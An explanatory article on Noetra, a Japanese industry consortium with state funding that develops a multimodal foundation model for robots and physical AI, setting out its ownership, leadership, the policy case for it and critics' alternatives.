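# Japan AI Foundation Model Development (now Noetra): the plan for a Japanese foundation model for robots and industry

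## The company, its owners and the state programme

Noetra Corp. is a Tokyo company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) for robots and industrial machines. Four large Japanese firms, SoftBank Corp. (telecommunications), NEC (computing and electronics), Honda (cars) and Sony Group, founded it in 2026 as Japan AI Foundation Model Development. Forty other companies and organisations have since bought shares. Noetra's task is to build a large AI model in Japan that other firms can adapt to their own machines. The Japanese government has promised up to 1 trillion yen over five years for the programme that supports this work.

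Opinions split as soon as the work began in July 2026. According to *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), a commentary from the market research firm IDC, some observers praised a "homegrown, all-Japan" achievement, while others dismissed the project as dependence on a single vendor, the American chip company Nvidia. People also disagree about whether Japan needs its own model, and whether a company with 44 owners, starting years after the American and Chinese leaders, can build one that factories will want to use.

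### The basic terms

A *foundation model* is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks. The most familiar are the language models behind chatbots. Such a model consists mostly of numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*, that determine its output for any given input. These numbers start out random. In *pretraining*, the first and usually the longest stage of training, the developer runs very large amounts of data through the model with parts held back, such as the next word of a text. The model guesses the missing part, and a program measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions the model can handle grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, although nobody entered any of these by hand. Shorter stages of training then teach it to follow instructions. The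 number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size, and press reports have put the planned Japanese model at about one trillion.

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights, so others can download the model and run it on their own computers under the developer's licence. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers have to send their data there. Noetra's plan falls somewhere between the two. According to the project summary *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業* from NEDO, the national research and development agency that runs the programme, Noetra will start releasing the trained weights within Japan before the project ends.

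A *multimodal* model handles several kinds of data, such as text, images, video and sound. Noetra wants one because its model is meant for *physical AI*, which perceives the physical world and acts in it through robots, vehicles or industrial machines. Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. In *What Is "Noetra," the 44-Company Alliance Led by SoftBank?*, the consultant Ryuta Hamamoto (2026) gives the example of a physical AI robot that works out how to grip an unfamiliar part and then assembles it.

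*Sovereign AI* is AI that a country can build, run and keep running under its own law and control. Asia Times quoted Noetra's president as worrying that, if Japan relies on foreign models, confidential company data may leave the country and a foreign supplier or government may cut off the service. Running a foreign model in a Japanese data centre may address the first risk but not the second.

### From registration to launch

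Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) was supporting model developers well before Noetra existed. NEDO has supplied them with computing power under the GENIAC scheme since February 2024, according to its basic plan for the successor programme. That programme, which METI calls FRONTia, covers multimodal foundation models for AI robots and physical AI. NEDO took applications for it from 24 March until noon on 22 April (NEDO, 2026).

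By then the company was probably already registered. The best available registration date is January 2026, from a post by the business blogger Daisuke Imaizumi, *【ジェンスン・フアン×赤澤経産相】日本のフィジカルAIを背負って立つNoetra（ノエトラ）とは何をする会社なのか？* (2026). This is weak evidence, because Imaizumi had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, research and write that part of the post, though it has a footnote to Noetra's press release. Other accounts range from "early 2026" to "around spring", and Hamamoto suspects that reporters treated different events as the founding, namely the incorporation, the main investments and the change of name. That would explain why the first news stories, which were about who had taken shares, made the company sound newly founded in April. An extract from the commercial register would give the exact date.

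Those first stories appeared on Sunday 12 April 2026, in the middle of the application period. Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI* cited "informed sources" who said that SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda had each taken more than 10% of a new company, that several other firms were negotiating for smaller stakes, and that the company planned to apply to NEDO. Engineers from SoftBank and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI developer, were to join the work.

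The business daily Nikkei reported more detail, some of which reached English readers through other outlets. SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI* (2026) relayed a plan to hire about 100 AI engineers, with a senior SoftBank executive as president. It also named Nippon Steel, Kobe Steel and the three "megabanks" (Mizuho, MUFG and Sumitomo Mitsui) as smaller investors. The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer* relayed the target of roughly one trillion parameters by the end of the decade. None of these numbers is a company commitment, and the founders' joint announcement in July gave neither a parameter count nor a headcount.

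The April coverage was also unclear about which SoftBank company was involved. SiliconANGLE named SoftBank Group, the investment company that led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in 2025. But Noetra's founder is SoftBank Corp., the SoftBank Group subsidiary that runs a mobile network in Japan.

The company took its present name in June, according to Imaizumi. The change came no later than 30 June, when NEDO's selection notice, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*, gave the name as "Noetra", with the founding name in brackets. Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026) also uses the new name and is dated 16 June, but it refers to the 30 June selection as a past event. The date is probably an error for 16 July, so it cannot be used to date the name change more precisely.

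On 30 June METI's minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced after a cabinet meeting that the project had won state support. NEDO's notice lists one award, shared by Noetra and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a large public research body. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* put the aid at 387.3 billion yen, which covers only the first fiscal year (April to March).

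Noetra began operating the next day, 1 July, as both Imaizumi's post and a Taiwanese news story, *日本集結44家企業與輝達 共建工業AI主權算力* (吳, 2026), report. It launched publicly on 16 July at an event in Japan with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, where it presented its investors and its plan for a computing centre with about 27,500 Nvidia chips. That date marks the start of what the founders call "full-scale" research, and some reports have treated it as the date the alliance was formed.

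### The shareholders

The figure of 44 investors includes the four founders. Their joint release, Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, gives "a total of 44 companies and organizations" and lists the founders among them. The headline of ケータイ Watch's *Noetraら、フィジカルAIに向けて国産AI開発を本格始動 ソフトバンクら44社が出資* (2026) also counts SoftBank among the 44, and IDC describes 44 funders "with four of them at its core". The main exception is The Next Web's *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* (2026), which counts "a further 44" on top of the founders, implying 48. This error most likely comes from the recruiting target. According to Asia Times, Noetra was looking for about 40 companies in addition to its four founders before the launch, and it recruited 40.

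The joint release names 42 of the 44 under the heading "Major participating companies". They include the robot and machine-tool makers FANUC, Yaskawa, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak, several of which compete directly. JFE Steel has joined the two steelmakers from the April reports. The list also includes all three megabanks, three insurers, two construction companies, the power generator JERA, the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo and the parcel group SG Holdings. Much of the electronics industry is taking part (Hitachi, Fujitsu, Mitsubishi Electric, Toshiba, Sharp and Murata), as is the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron. Three shareholders, Preferred Networks, Sakana AI and the Matsuo Institute, develop AI themselves. Hamamoto, drawing on press reports, divides the 44 into about 28 manufacturers and 16 others.

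Some investors have confirmed their involvement separately. OMRON (2026), which makes sensors and factory controls, announced on launch day that it was joining and mentioned integrating field data, the records that machines and workers produce on the job. The robot maker FANUC announced its investment a week later (*Investment in Noetra Corp*, 2026).

The size of each shareholder's stake is not public, and Imaizumi noted that the July documents did not give the total capital either. The only available figures are from April reports that each of the four founders held more than 10%, which would give them over 40% together. On those figures, SoftBank could hold 11%, level with its partners, or a majority. The Decoder, following Nikkei, called the firm a "Softbank unit", which suggests control, while IDC wrote that the 44 had taken "modest equity stakes". The founders' percentages may also have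 changed, since most of the other 40 shareholders joined after April and any new shares would have diluted the founders' stakes.

SoftBank's weight in the project does not rest on shares alone, however. It supplied the president, and it promised in July to provide computing infrastructure. The founders' expected contributions look rather different in the April press reports and in the statements that their chief executives signed three months later:

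| Founder | Role in the April press reports | What its chief executive said in July |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank Corp. | Develops the model together with NEC; provides the president and engineers | Will provide "AI infrastructure and other resources" |
| NEC | Develops the model together with SoftBank | Will contribute its experience of building foundation models from scratch, then build specialised models on top of Noetra's |
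| Honda | First to use the model, in its autonomous vehicles | Will draw on its manufacturing expertise and help bring results into use, in fields including mobility and robotics |
| Sony Group | Connected with robotics and gaming hardware | Will apply what it learns in entertainment and in semiconductors |

Honda's reported role as first user is the most concrete item in the middle column, but Honda's president, Toshihiro Mibe, did not repeat it. Sony's chief executive, Hiroki Totoki, spoke mainly about what Sony would gain from the project. Only SoftBank and NEC, the two founders the press had named as developers, said specifically what they would contribute. According to the joint release, engineers on loan from member companies form the core of Noetra's research staff, so Honda and Sony may be contributing people without having said how many.

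Toyota, Japan's largest carmaker, and NTT, the country's largest telecommunications group, are not among the 42 named investors. Two investors remain unnamed, so either company could be one of them, but it would be odd to leave companies of that size off a list of major participants. Honda is the only carmaker on the list.

Toyota has been pursuing physical AI in other ways. Its Frontier Research Center has begun joint research with Preferred Networks, and according to Asia Times the two plan to test robots after Preferred Networks releases its next AI chips in 2027. According to the Taiwanese report, Toyota is also working with Nvidia separately. These projects do not rule out a stake in Noetra, since FANUC, Yaskawa, Hitachi and Fujitsu have their own Nvidia projects and still invested.

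The only explanations for NTT's absence are conjecture. Imaizumi read it as a sign that SoftBank, a direct competitor of NTT, was in charge. He also wondered whether METI had kept to manufacturers and passed over telecommunications companies, which he associates with a different ministry. The second idea fits poorly with the list, which includes KDDI Research, the research arm of another of SoftBank's mobile competitors.

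### Who runs it and who does the research

Hironobu Tamba (spelled Tanba in some English reports) is Noetra's president and chief executive. IDC says he led Sarashina, SoftBank's family of Japanese language models. Reports conflict on whether he has left SoftBank. The Next Web wrote that he "left SoftBank" for Noetra. Asia Times referred to him in the present tense as a senior executive officer of SoftBank Corp., and 中财网's *日本AI机器人Noetra* (2026), a Chinese summary published the same day as The Next Web's story, said explicitly that he holds both posts. He seems to have kept his SoftBank position, at least as of July. This affects how far the other 43 shareholders can regard Noetra's management as independent of SoftBank, its most prominent owner.

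Daisuke Okanohara, co-founder and chief executive of Preferred Networks, another shareholder, leads model development at Noetra as director of the joint research project. Preferred Networks has also lent engineers from the team behind its language model, PLaMo, including the team's leader, Daisuke Tanaka. IDC analyst Shinya Kato considers the technical side "on solid ground" because few people in Japan have built a foundation model from scratch and several of them now work on this one. The project's president and technical head come from two firms that sell their own language models.

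FRONTia has two tracks, which METI's GENIAC (2026) site calls the Development Track, under Noetra, and the Exploratory Track, under AIST. According to NEDO's project summary, Noetra builds the models and supplies them to users, starting with a language model and adding images, sound and physical space in later years. AIST leads research that may prove useful later, covering theory, component technologies and model architecture.

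AIST is to do this with universities and institutes in Japan and abroad. Nikkei counted 13, including the Institute of Science Tokyo, Cambridge and Oxford, according to 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026). They will work on five themes, including image and video generation and human-robot coordination. AIST is to channel their results into Noetra's models.

The two tracks overlap a good deal, although the plan separates a company with products to deliver from a research network with more time. NEDO wants them run as one, AIST has engineers on loan to Noetra, and Okanohara is also a technical director on AIST's side. With the same person on both tracks, useful findings from the universities can reach Noetra quickly. But the exploratory research may shift towards whatever the next model release needs, and nothing published so far indicates how AIST would protect it.

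Noetra's shareholders and leadership appear unchanged from August to early December 2026, but the ownership of its main technical partner, Preferred Networks, is changing. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Japan's largest defence contractor and also missing from Noetra's list, signed a contract on 31 August to invest 10 billion yen in Preferred Networks and announced it on 16 September (Imaizumi, *三菱重工がPFNへ100億円出資*, 2026). The deal needed approval from Preferred Networks' shareholders, and the companies did not disclose the size of the stake. The money is for AI in infrastructure and national security, where the two firms formed an alliance in June. Preferred Networks therefore has a second large programme to staff while some of its most experienced model builders are on loan to Noetra.

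## The case for a Japanese foundation model

Some of the reasons supporters give for the project apply only if a Japanese developer trains the model from scratch, while others could be met by running a foreign open-weight model in Japan. Supporters rarely make this distinction, but only training from scratch requires a project on Noetra's scale.

Most of the reasons for building a Japanese foundation model are older than the company. On 23 December 2025, the Japanese cabinet adopted its first national AI plan, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), published by the Cabinet Office. The plan lists physical AI under the heading "Japan's Winning Strategy" and gives METI responsibility for foundation models that use little energy. It does not name the project, but NEDO's March 2026 basic plan for the programme cites it as the policy that the project carries out.

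The government's next plan describes Noetra's task much more closely. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated two days before Noetra's launch, the Cabinet Office gives METI the job of promoting multimodal foundation models that use Japan's field data. It also wants foundation models for physical AI to be developed in Japan. The stated aim is open "AI Sovereignty", which falls well short of self-sufficiency because it means avoiding excessive dependence on any one country or company while still dividing the work with friendly countries.

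### Keeping the factory running

Noetra's president, Tamba, warned of a foreign cut-off before the company existed, when he was head of SoftBank's language-model subsidiary. He gave the warning in *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*, which SoftBank (2025) published in English that October as part of its annual report to investors. The Asia Times quotation comes from that interview.

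Tamba asked readers to imagine that a foreign AI controls a manufacturer's production line. Then a foreign law changes or an international dispute breaks out, the manufacturer suddenly loses the right to use the AI, and the line stops. The argument's premises are that manufacturers will give AI this much control and that a foreign government or supplier may withdraw the AI at short notice. Tamba concluded that Japan needs AI that it controls, with Japanese developers building the model and choosing its training data, customer data staying in Japanese data centres run by Japanese staff, and Japanese law governing all of it.

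He gave no example of a factory losing its AI this way. But a foreign government has recently restricted other supplies to Japan. On 29 June 2026, the day before METI chose Noetra, China's commerce ministry put 20 Japanese companies and organisations on its export control list. Reporters raised this at the press conference where Akazawa announced the choice. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), he acknowledged that China's controls on rare earths and other minerals were already delaying permits and customs checks for Japanese firms.

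The factory example supports running a model in Japan, whoever trained it. If the manufacturer holds a copy of the weights, nobody abroad can switch the model off, though a new law or a licence dispute could still make using it risky.

Tamba's second argument in the same interview does require *training* in Japan. A very large model, he said, is too slow and expensive for everyday business use, so developers use it as a "teacher" that generates training data, such as questions with worked answers. They then train a smaller, cheaper "student" model on that data for customers to use. The student's quality depends on the teacher's, and a Japanese developer who relies on a foreign teacher could lose the freedom to make new students if a licence or regulation changes. It could keep using its existing models but might not be able to improve them.

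The teacher argument matters more to Noetra than the factory example because it explains why a robotics project should start with a very large model that is unlikely to run on board any robot. NEDO has included the same idea in the programme's goals. By March 2029, it wants a model that can supply synthetic data (training data that a model or simulator produces) to companies developing their own specialised or more efficient models.

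In its December plan, the Cabinet Office also argues that Japan can train people to build AI only if some of the research and development takes place in Japan. This is another reason for training a model in Japan, although it does not determine how large the model has to be.

### Keeping industrial data in Japan

NEDO argues that Japan needs a domestic multimodal model that companies can keep using without worry, because physical AI will probably have to take in data from Japanese industry and companies need to protect that data. The data includes information that competitors would want, such as machine settings and the habits of experienced workers. The Cabinet Office lists the leakage of trade secrets overseas among the risks that its data policy has to address.

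In the founders' joint release at Noetra's launch, SoftBank's chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, described the data of Japanese industry as a key source of competitive strength and said he wanted companies to be able to use it securely "within Japan". At the launch event, according to GENIAC's report, Nvidia's Jensen Huang called Japan's industrial know-how a national asset and said that the country "should not outsource its national intellectual capital". Both men have a commercial interest in this argument, since SoftBank has data centres to sell and Nvidia has chips.

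Tamba told SoftBank's investors that a good foreign model is a valid choice for summarising general information, but that the case for a Japanese one is stronger the more confidential the material is. In an August explainer, SoftBank (2025) lists defence, healthcare and education as fields where governments and domestic companies may need control over the AI they use.

Most of this only requires running the model in Japan. A manufacturer can download open weights and train its copy further on its own records without sending any data abroad. Miyakawa's sentence is about having a secure place to use data, and it does not specify who should have trained the model. The argument supports training a model in Japan from the start only if many companies' data will be used to pretrain one shared model, because someone in Japan would then have to do the pretraining. NEDO's phrase about "taking in"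 industrial data could mean either shared pretraining or each company training its own copy. It is also unclear whether companies would give such data to a firm that their competitors partly own.

### The digital deficit

Japan pays foreign companies far more for digital services than it earns from selling its own. The Japanese press and government call this gap the *digital deficit*. It was 6.7 trillion yen in 2025, according to *国際収支統計が映す近年の日本経済の特徴*, Shotaro Kugo's 2026 analysis of the balance of payments for the Institute for International Monetary Affairs in Tokyo. The deficit cancelled out Japan's surplus from travel, mostly the spending of foreign tourists, which was also 6.7 trillion yen that year.

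In its project summary, NEDO expects the deficit to grow as AI spreads, because Japanese developers now build their specialised models on top of foreign ones. Tamba cited the history of his own industry. Japanese mobile carriers once ran their own platforms, with handsets made for their networks and content services that they controlled. Foreign smartphone operating systems and app stores then replaced those platforms, and the income went abroad. He called this a "bitter experience" that Japan must not repeat with AI.

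The 6.7 trillion yen is not a bill for AI, though. Kugo divides it up as follows:

| Part of the 2025 digital deficit | Trillion yen |
|---|---|
| Professional and management consulting | 2.5 |
| Telecommunications, computer and information services | 2.4 |
| Copyright fees and other items (the remainder) | about 1.8 |

The second row includes payments for foreign software and cloud services, and would presumably include payments for foreign AI services. A model for robots would do little to reduce consulting fees. After widening sharply in the early 2020s, the deficit shrank slightly in 2025, partly because Japanese firms sold more computer and information services abroad (2.2 trillion yen). The supporters' argument therefore depends on a forecast that every company will have to pay for AI, as consumers came to do for smartphones, and that foreign firms will collect the payments.

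Running a free open-weight model on Japanese servers would also avoid most of those payments. Tamba's platform argument is different, because a platform's owner sets the terms for everyone who builds on it, and only a developer with its own model can own the platform. The Cabinet Office's December plan also proposes reducing the deficit by selling more abroad. Akazawa said in June that some Japanese companies may use Noetra's model in their business overseas, but they could also build products for export on a foreign model.

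### Energy

The official documents give a prominent place to an argument about energy, the least familiar of the arguments for a Japanese model. Japan produces little of its own energy, and NEDO reasons that if AI use grows explosively, saving electricity will be more urgent for Japan than for other countries. But as long as Japanese developers build on foreign models, the efficiency of Japanese AI will depend on foreign developers, whose decisions will follow their own business strategies and their countries' industrial structure and energy supply. A developer with access to cheap gas, for instance, has less reason to save electricity. NEDO calls this a large risk for "GX" (green transformation), the government's programme for moving the economy away from fossil fuels.

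This is an argument for training a model in Japan. Before training begins, a developer determines much of a model's electricity use by choosing its size and how many of its parameters process each piece of input. Someone who downloads the finished model can compress it or train a smaller one from it, but has to start from another developer's design.

Like Tamba, NEDO reconciles the goal of efficiency with a model of about one trillion parameters by treating the large model as the foundation for "high-efficiency models", which companies would use from day to day. NEDO also expects AI to help factories use less energy in production, but an efficient foreign model could do that just as well.

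### Why the state should pay

NEDO gives two reasons why Japanese companies will not build such a model with their own money. The first is the initial cost. A globally competitive model requires a large number of specialised chips before it earns anything, and NEDO doubts that any one private company in Japan can provide them.

The other reason is that demand is uncertain. NEDO writes that whether a market for a general-purpose Japanese model exists may depend heavily on foreign export controls and on how far foreign governments apply them outside their own territory. NEDO does not explain why, but presumably few Japanese customers will pay for a domestic model that may be weaker while American ones are freely available. If the US government restricted access to American models, almost every customer would want a domestic one at once, and building it would take at least several years. The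 state can treat the cost of developing a model in advance as insurance, whereas a private investor cannot plan around a decision that a foreign government may never take.

NEDO uses this reasoning to explain why it is commissioning the work instead of leaving it to the market. The argument is about who should pay, and it is convincing only to someone who already accepts, on other grounds, that Japan ought to train its own model. The insurance idea does, however, add a risk that Tamba's factory example leaves out: a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using that model but could still be refused the next one.

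### Leading where Japan has machines and data

The arguments so far are defensive, but Akazawa's is about where Japan could win. At the June press conference he named four sources of data: care for the elderly, disaster response, factories, and the clean-up of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, which suffered meltdowns in 2011. "Our playing field is where big data is available," he said. At Noetra's launch he added that Japan has an older population and more disasters than almost any other country, and that these apparent weaknesses produce the data. At Fukushima, for example, engineers have to adapt sensors and cameras to intense radiation, and the records of that work exist nowhere else.

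The argument assumes that good physical AI depends on data from real workplaces, and that Japan has more or better data of this kind than its rivals. If both are true, Japan should invest in physical AI rather than general chatbots, where it is years behind. Supporters admit that Japan is behind. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, said at the launch that Japan still has difficulty competing with the most advanced models. He called physical AI "truly a battle we cannot afford to lose". In an interview relayed by The Next Web, Tamba described Noetra as a last chance for Japan to matter in the coming wave of AI.

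Seisanzai Japan's *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026) reports that the Japanese government expects the world market for AI robots to reach about 60 trillion yen by 2040 and wants Japan to have a third of it. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, reported a much smaller private estimate of $6.76 billion for physical AI within Japan by 2035, or roughly 1.1 trillion yen at mid-2026 exchange rates. The two figures cover different years and territories, so they do not strictly conflict, but both are uncertain forecasts.

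Two Turing Award winners, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, sent video messages to the launch. Both said that Japan's strength in manufacturing and robotics puts it in a good position, but in GENIAC's summary neither addressed whether Japan has to train its own large model. Akazawa's argument is a strong reason to collect Japanese data and train specialised models on it in Japan, but it doesn't show that Japan needs its own large model either. A company could train the specialised models on top of a foreign open-weight model, unless the data has to be included in pretraining to be fully useful. When a reporter suggested in June that people might see an all-Japanese model as less competitive than American and Chinese ones, Akazawa pointed to AIST's research partners in the United States, Canada, France and the United Kingdom but did not say how the model would compare.

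### The missing workers and the 10 million robots

Japan's labour shortage underlies the case for the model. DIGITIMES cites a projected shortfall of 11 million workers by 2040. METI's AI Robotics Strategy has a target of about 10 million AI robots in use in Japan by the same year. The ministry revised the strategy on the day it chose Noetra, adding restaurants, food and drink manufacturing, and healthcare, for a total of 18 fields. Akazawa called Noetra's model a key project under the strategy.

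METI has not said that it based the target on one robot for each missing worker, though the two numbers are close. A robot may do much less than a person's job or, in a factory, much more. As The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) notes, AI robots still do only limited work in real settings despite heavy investment.

The shortage is a reason to want capable robots soon, whoever makes them and wherever their models are trained. For supporters of Noetra, it also makes Tamba's argument more important. A country could manage if a foreign supplier withdrew the software for a few thousand AI robots. It would be in serious trouble if it relied on 10 million of them in its kitchens, hospitals and factories and had no workers to replace them.

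## The case against, and the cheaper alternatives

Noetra's critics mostly accept that Japan needs capable robots and that relying on one foreign supplier is risky. They doubt that training a very large model from scratch in a company with 44 owners is the answer.

### Too late and too small

The day after the first reports of the alliance, 邵 and 李 (2026) interviewed Fu Borui, a researcher at Shanghai International Studies University, for *试图改变落后局面,受到多重因素制约,日企联手开发本土AI基础模型*. Fu said that Japan had put little capital into AI in the early years, so it lacks the computing power and data to train the largest models and has yet to produce a competitive one. Japanese companies have also been slow to use AI, which deprives developers of the feedback they need to improve it. According to the article, 49.7% of Japanese companies have a policy on using generative AI, compared with 84.8% in the United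 States. Fu thinks that Japan turned to physical AI because it had already fallen behind in general models, but that the choice suits the country's strengths.

The interview appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with little reason to flatter a Japanese competitor. But 磯野 and 熊谷 (2026), two researchers at JETRO's Institute of Developing Economies in Japan, described the race in similar terms that week in *日本とASEAN・グローバルサウスが構築すべき非覇権型AI協力の枠組み*. They do not discuss Noetra. They write that American and Chinese companies are overwhelmingly ahead and that Japan spreads its research money and staff too thinly to match them alone. They praise LLM-jp-4, a language model that Japan's National Institute of Informatics released in April, and see a security benefit in having it, but they regard it as a good model for Japanese speakers, not one that can compete on the world market.

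They conclude that Japan should compete to lead on trust and safety, which they call AI's "conscience", and leave the contest over its "brain" to others. Among other things, they propose an international standard for the safety layer of physical AI, a separate control system outside the model that limits what a car or robot can do. Japan's experience in industrial robotics and safety engineering would be a major advantage in this work, which does not require a Japanese foundation model.

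Noetra's schedule adds to the worry that it is too late. According to the release from Honda and the other founders, construction of the computing centre will start in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. Until then, Noetra will use other Japanese providers' computers. Its multimodal model is due by fiscal 2028, and Noetra is aiming for AI that understands physical space in fiscal 2030. Shinya Kato of IDC, who thinks well of Noetra's engineers, calls the wait for the centre "by no means short in the fast-moving world of AI".

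Supporters can reply that Noetra, as Asia Times reported, does not aim to compete with OpenAI or other developers of advanced general models. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* describes putting AI into machines that Japan already makes as a narrower and more plausible bet than building a leading general-purpose lab. This only partly answers the criticism, because Noetra will start with a language model, the area where its foreign competitors are strongest. If its large "teacher" model is much weaker than models that anyone can download, companies will have little reason to use it to train smaller ones.

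### Dependence on American chips

The planned centre will use Nvidia's processors, racks and networking equipment throughout. The Next Web wrote that Japan had "handed the entire stack to a single American vendor", and that sovereignty here means owning the models while renting the chips. Kato thinks Japan has entrusted its sovereignty over computing to Nvidia, and that using the technology could deepen the dependence.

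Kato nevertheless thinks that people who dismiss the project on these grounds are missing the point. Japan is trying to keep ownership of the field data and the resulting models, and he is more concerned about whether those models will be usable. Chips already installed in Japan, unlike an online service, would also probably keep working after a cut-off, at least until they needed replacing. On that reasoning, the project is most exposed before June 2028, while the chips are still on order.

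### The record of state-backed alliances

Asia Times, which is broadly favourable to Noetra, conceded that "another Japanese industry-bureaucracy combine" would deserve considerable scepticism if Japan had nothing else. It cited the country's independent AI developers, such as Sakana AI and Preferred Networks, as a reason for less scepticism.

The obvious precedent is the Fifth Generation Computer project, a ten-year, 54-billion-yen attempt by METI's predecessor to build a machine that could reason and understand language. It ended in 1992 short of its aims. According to a history of Japanese AI on the Chinese news site 环球网, this was because people had to enter so much knowledge by hand and because so large a project was difficult to manage. The same history cites Mitsuru Ishizuka, a professor at Waseda University, who argues that successful technologies improve through use, and that few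 people used what the project produced. If he is right, the number of factories that adopt Noetra's first releases will be an early test of the plan.

Fu and Kato also have doubts about the alliance itself. Fu grants that public money will help with the cost of computing and that pooling engineers will break down barriers between companies. But Fu thinks an alliance of established firms cannot overcome their aversion to risk, or create the mobile workforce and tolerance of failure that new technology needs. Kato warns that the result could be "optimal for no one" if each investor pushes for a model that suits its own products.

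### What robots lack

Another objection is that robots need better physical skills more than they need a bigger general model. Existing models can name the objects on a workbench and list the steps of an assembly job. But a robot that follows those steps may still drop the part because it has too little training data on weight, grip and friction, and a larger model trained on text and pictures may not fill that gap. On this view, Japan should fund recordings of robot movements, better robot hands and places to test them.

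David Ha, co-founder and chief executive of Sakana AI, has made a broader argument against relying on size. In its report on a symposium it held in Tokyo on 26 October, Sakana AI (2026) quotes him as saying that adding ever more computing power and data is not the only way forward, because intelligence comes from constraints. He described an old experiment in which a program designed both the body and the controller of a two-legged robot. With no limits, the program produced a giant, brainless robot that fell over towards the goal. When he penalised size and energy use, it produced a small robot that walked like an insect.

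Ha also called foundation models one of the fastest-depreciating financial assets in human history. He was talking about AI companies in general, including his own, Sakana AI, and not about Noetra, in which Sakana AI is a shareholder. But his remark applies fairly strongly to Noetra's model, which may take until 2030 to finish.

His own company has since changed course. Sakana AI used to describe "training yet another large foundation model from scratch" as reinventing the wheel, but at the October symposium it announced that it would do so itself, with a series of language models provisionally called Sawara. Ha told CNBC that avoiding large foundation models was the right strategy when the company started three years ago, but that advances in AI have now made training from scratch practical, according to 凤凰网's *获英伟达投资，Sakana AI CEO称基础模型贬值最快、从零训练已可行* (2026). *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*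 (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Sawara is meant for Japanese industry and for reducing reliance on foreign technology in defence and cybersecurity. Some of its customers could therefore be Noetra's too.

Sawara supports both sides of the argument. The company behind it had avoided pretraining but now agrees with Noetra's supporters that Japan should be able to do it. But NEDO justified public funding partly by doubting that any single private company in Japan could provide enough chips, and this private company is making a start. The first Sawara model, due in spring 2027, will be small, so it will be weak evidence about who could afford to train a trillion-parameter model.

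### Adapting an open model

The simplest alternative is to download the best open-weight model available, which somebody else has already paid to pretrain. A Japanese developer would continue its training on Japanese text and factory records, then teach it particular jobs. The government could spend the savings on collecting data, buying robots and helping companies use them. These savings might be large. According to IDC, the first year's state funding alone equals more than half of Japan's 2025 market for AI infrastructure, and IDC thinks most of the money is probably for building computing capacity.

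This approach would also let work on the robots begin at once, without waiting for the computing centre. If Ha is right about depreciation, the foreign developer would bear most of the loss, and the Japanese developer could move its data to a better model whenever one came out. The data would also keep its value longer than any model trained on it.

IDC reported that in the week Noetra launched, its shareholders FANUC, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries committed to building on Nvidia's open models for physical AI, Cosmos and Isaac GR00T. Noetra will have to persuade them to switch to its own model or use it alongside Nvidia's.

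A recent language model shows how much adapting an existing model can achieve. On 25 November, Sakana AI announced Namazu Small, which has 30 billion parameters (*Sakana Namazu Small*, 2026). Sakana AI started from the pretrained version of Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Nano, continued the pretraining and carried out all the later training stages itself. In Sakana AI's own comparison on 25 benchmark tests, Namazu Small scored higher on average than Nvidia's finished version of Nemotron 3 Nano and also higher than Nemotron 3 Super, which is about four times as large.

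Namazu Small improved most at web research and at answering questions about long documents, and much less on questions it had to answer from memory. That could matter for Noetra, because one argument for pretraining in Japan is that a model may absorb industrial knowledge properly only during pretraining. The benchmarks covered language tasks, though, and a robot company would want the same comparison on a robot.

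Adaptation also leaves the developer dependent on the next foreign release. If Nvidia or a Chinese laboratory stopped publishing weights, Japan might fall further behind each year. NEDO sees reliance on foreign models as a problem the programme has to solve, so it is unlikely to accept an approach that increases it. Critics could answer that Japan can wait to build its own model until a cut-off looks likely, but by then it might be too late.

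### Combining existing models

Sakana AI offers another way to avoid relying on one supplier. Its Fugu service, launched on 22 June 2026, looks to the user like a single language model but passes the work to models from several companies. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among these models.

The standard version, Fugu, is a language model that picks one worker for each request. It does not write an answer itself, which keeps the delay short. As it reads the request, it computes a long list of numbers that represents the content. A small added layer turns that list into a score for each worker, and the system uses the scores to choose which worker gets the request.

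To train this selector, Sakana AI gave every worker the same questions several times, all with known answers, and averaged each worker's results. It converted the averages into target shares with a standard formula, the softmax:

p(j) = exp(r_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(r_k / τ)

Here r_j is the average score of worker j, the sum runs over all workers k, and τ determines how strongly the shares favor the best worker. For example, if τ is 0.2 and three workers average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, their shares are 61%, 37% and 2%. The selector learns to reproduce these shares, so it learns that the second worker is nearly as good as the first and the third is a poor choice.

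Single questions show little about how a worker handles a long job with tools and files, so Sakana AI added a further stage. It made many slightly altered copies of the selector, ran them on complete programming tasks and blended the most successful into the next version. The finished selector can change workers partway through a job. On one programming benchmark, it relied mainly on GPT-5.5 but switched to Claude Opus 4.8 at critical points in debugging.

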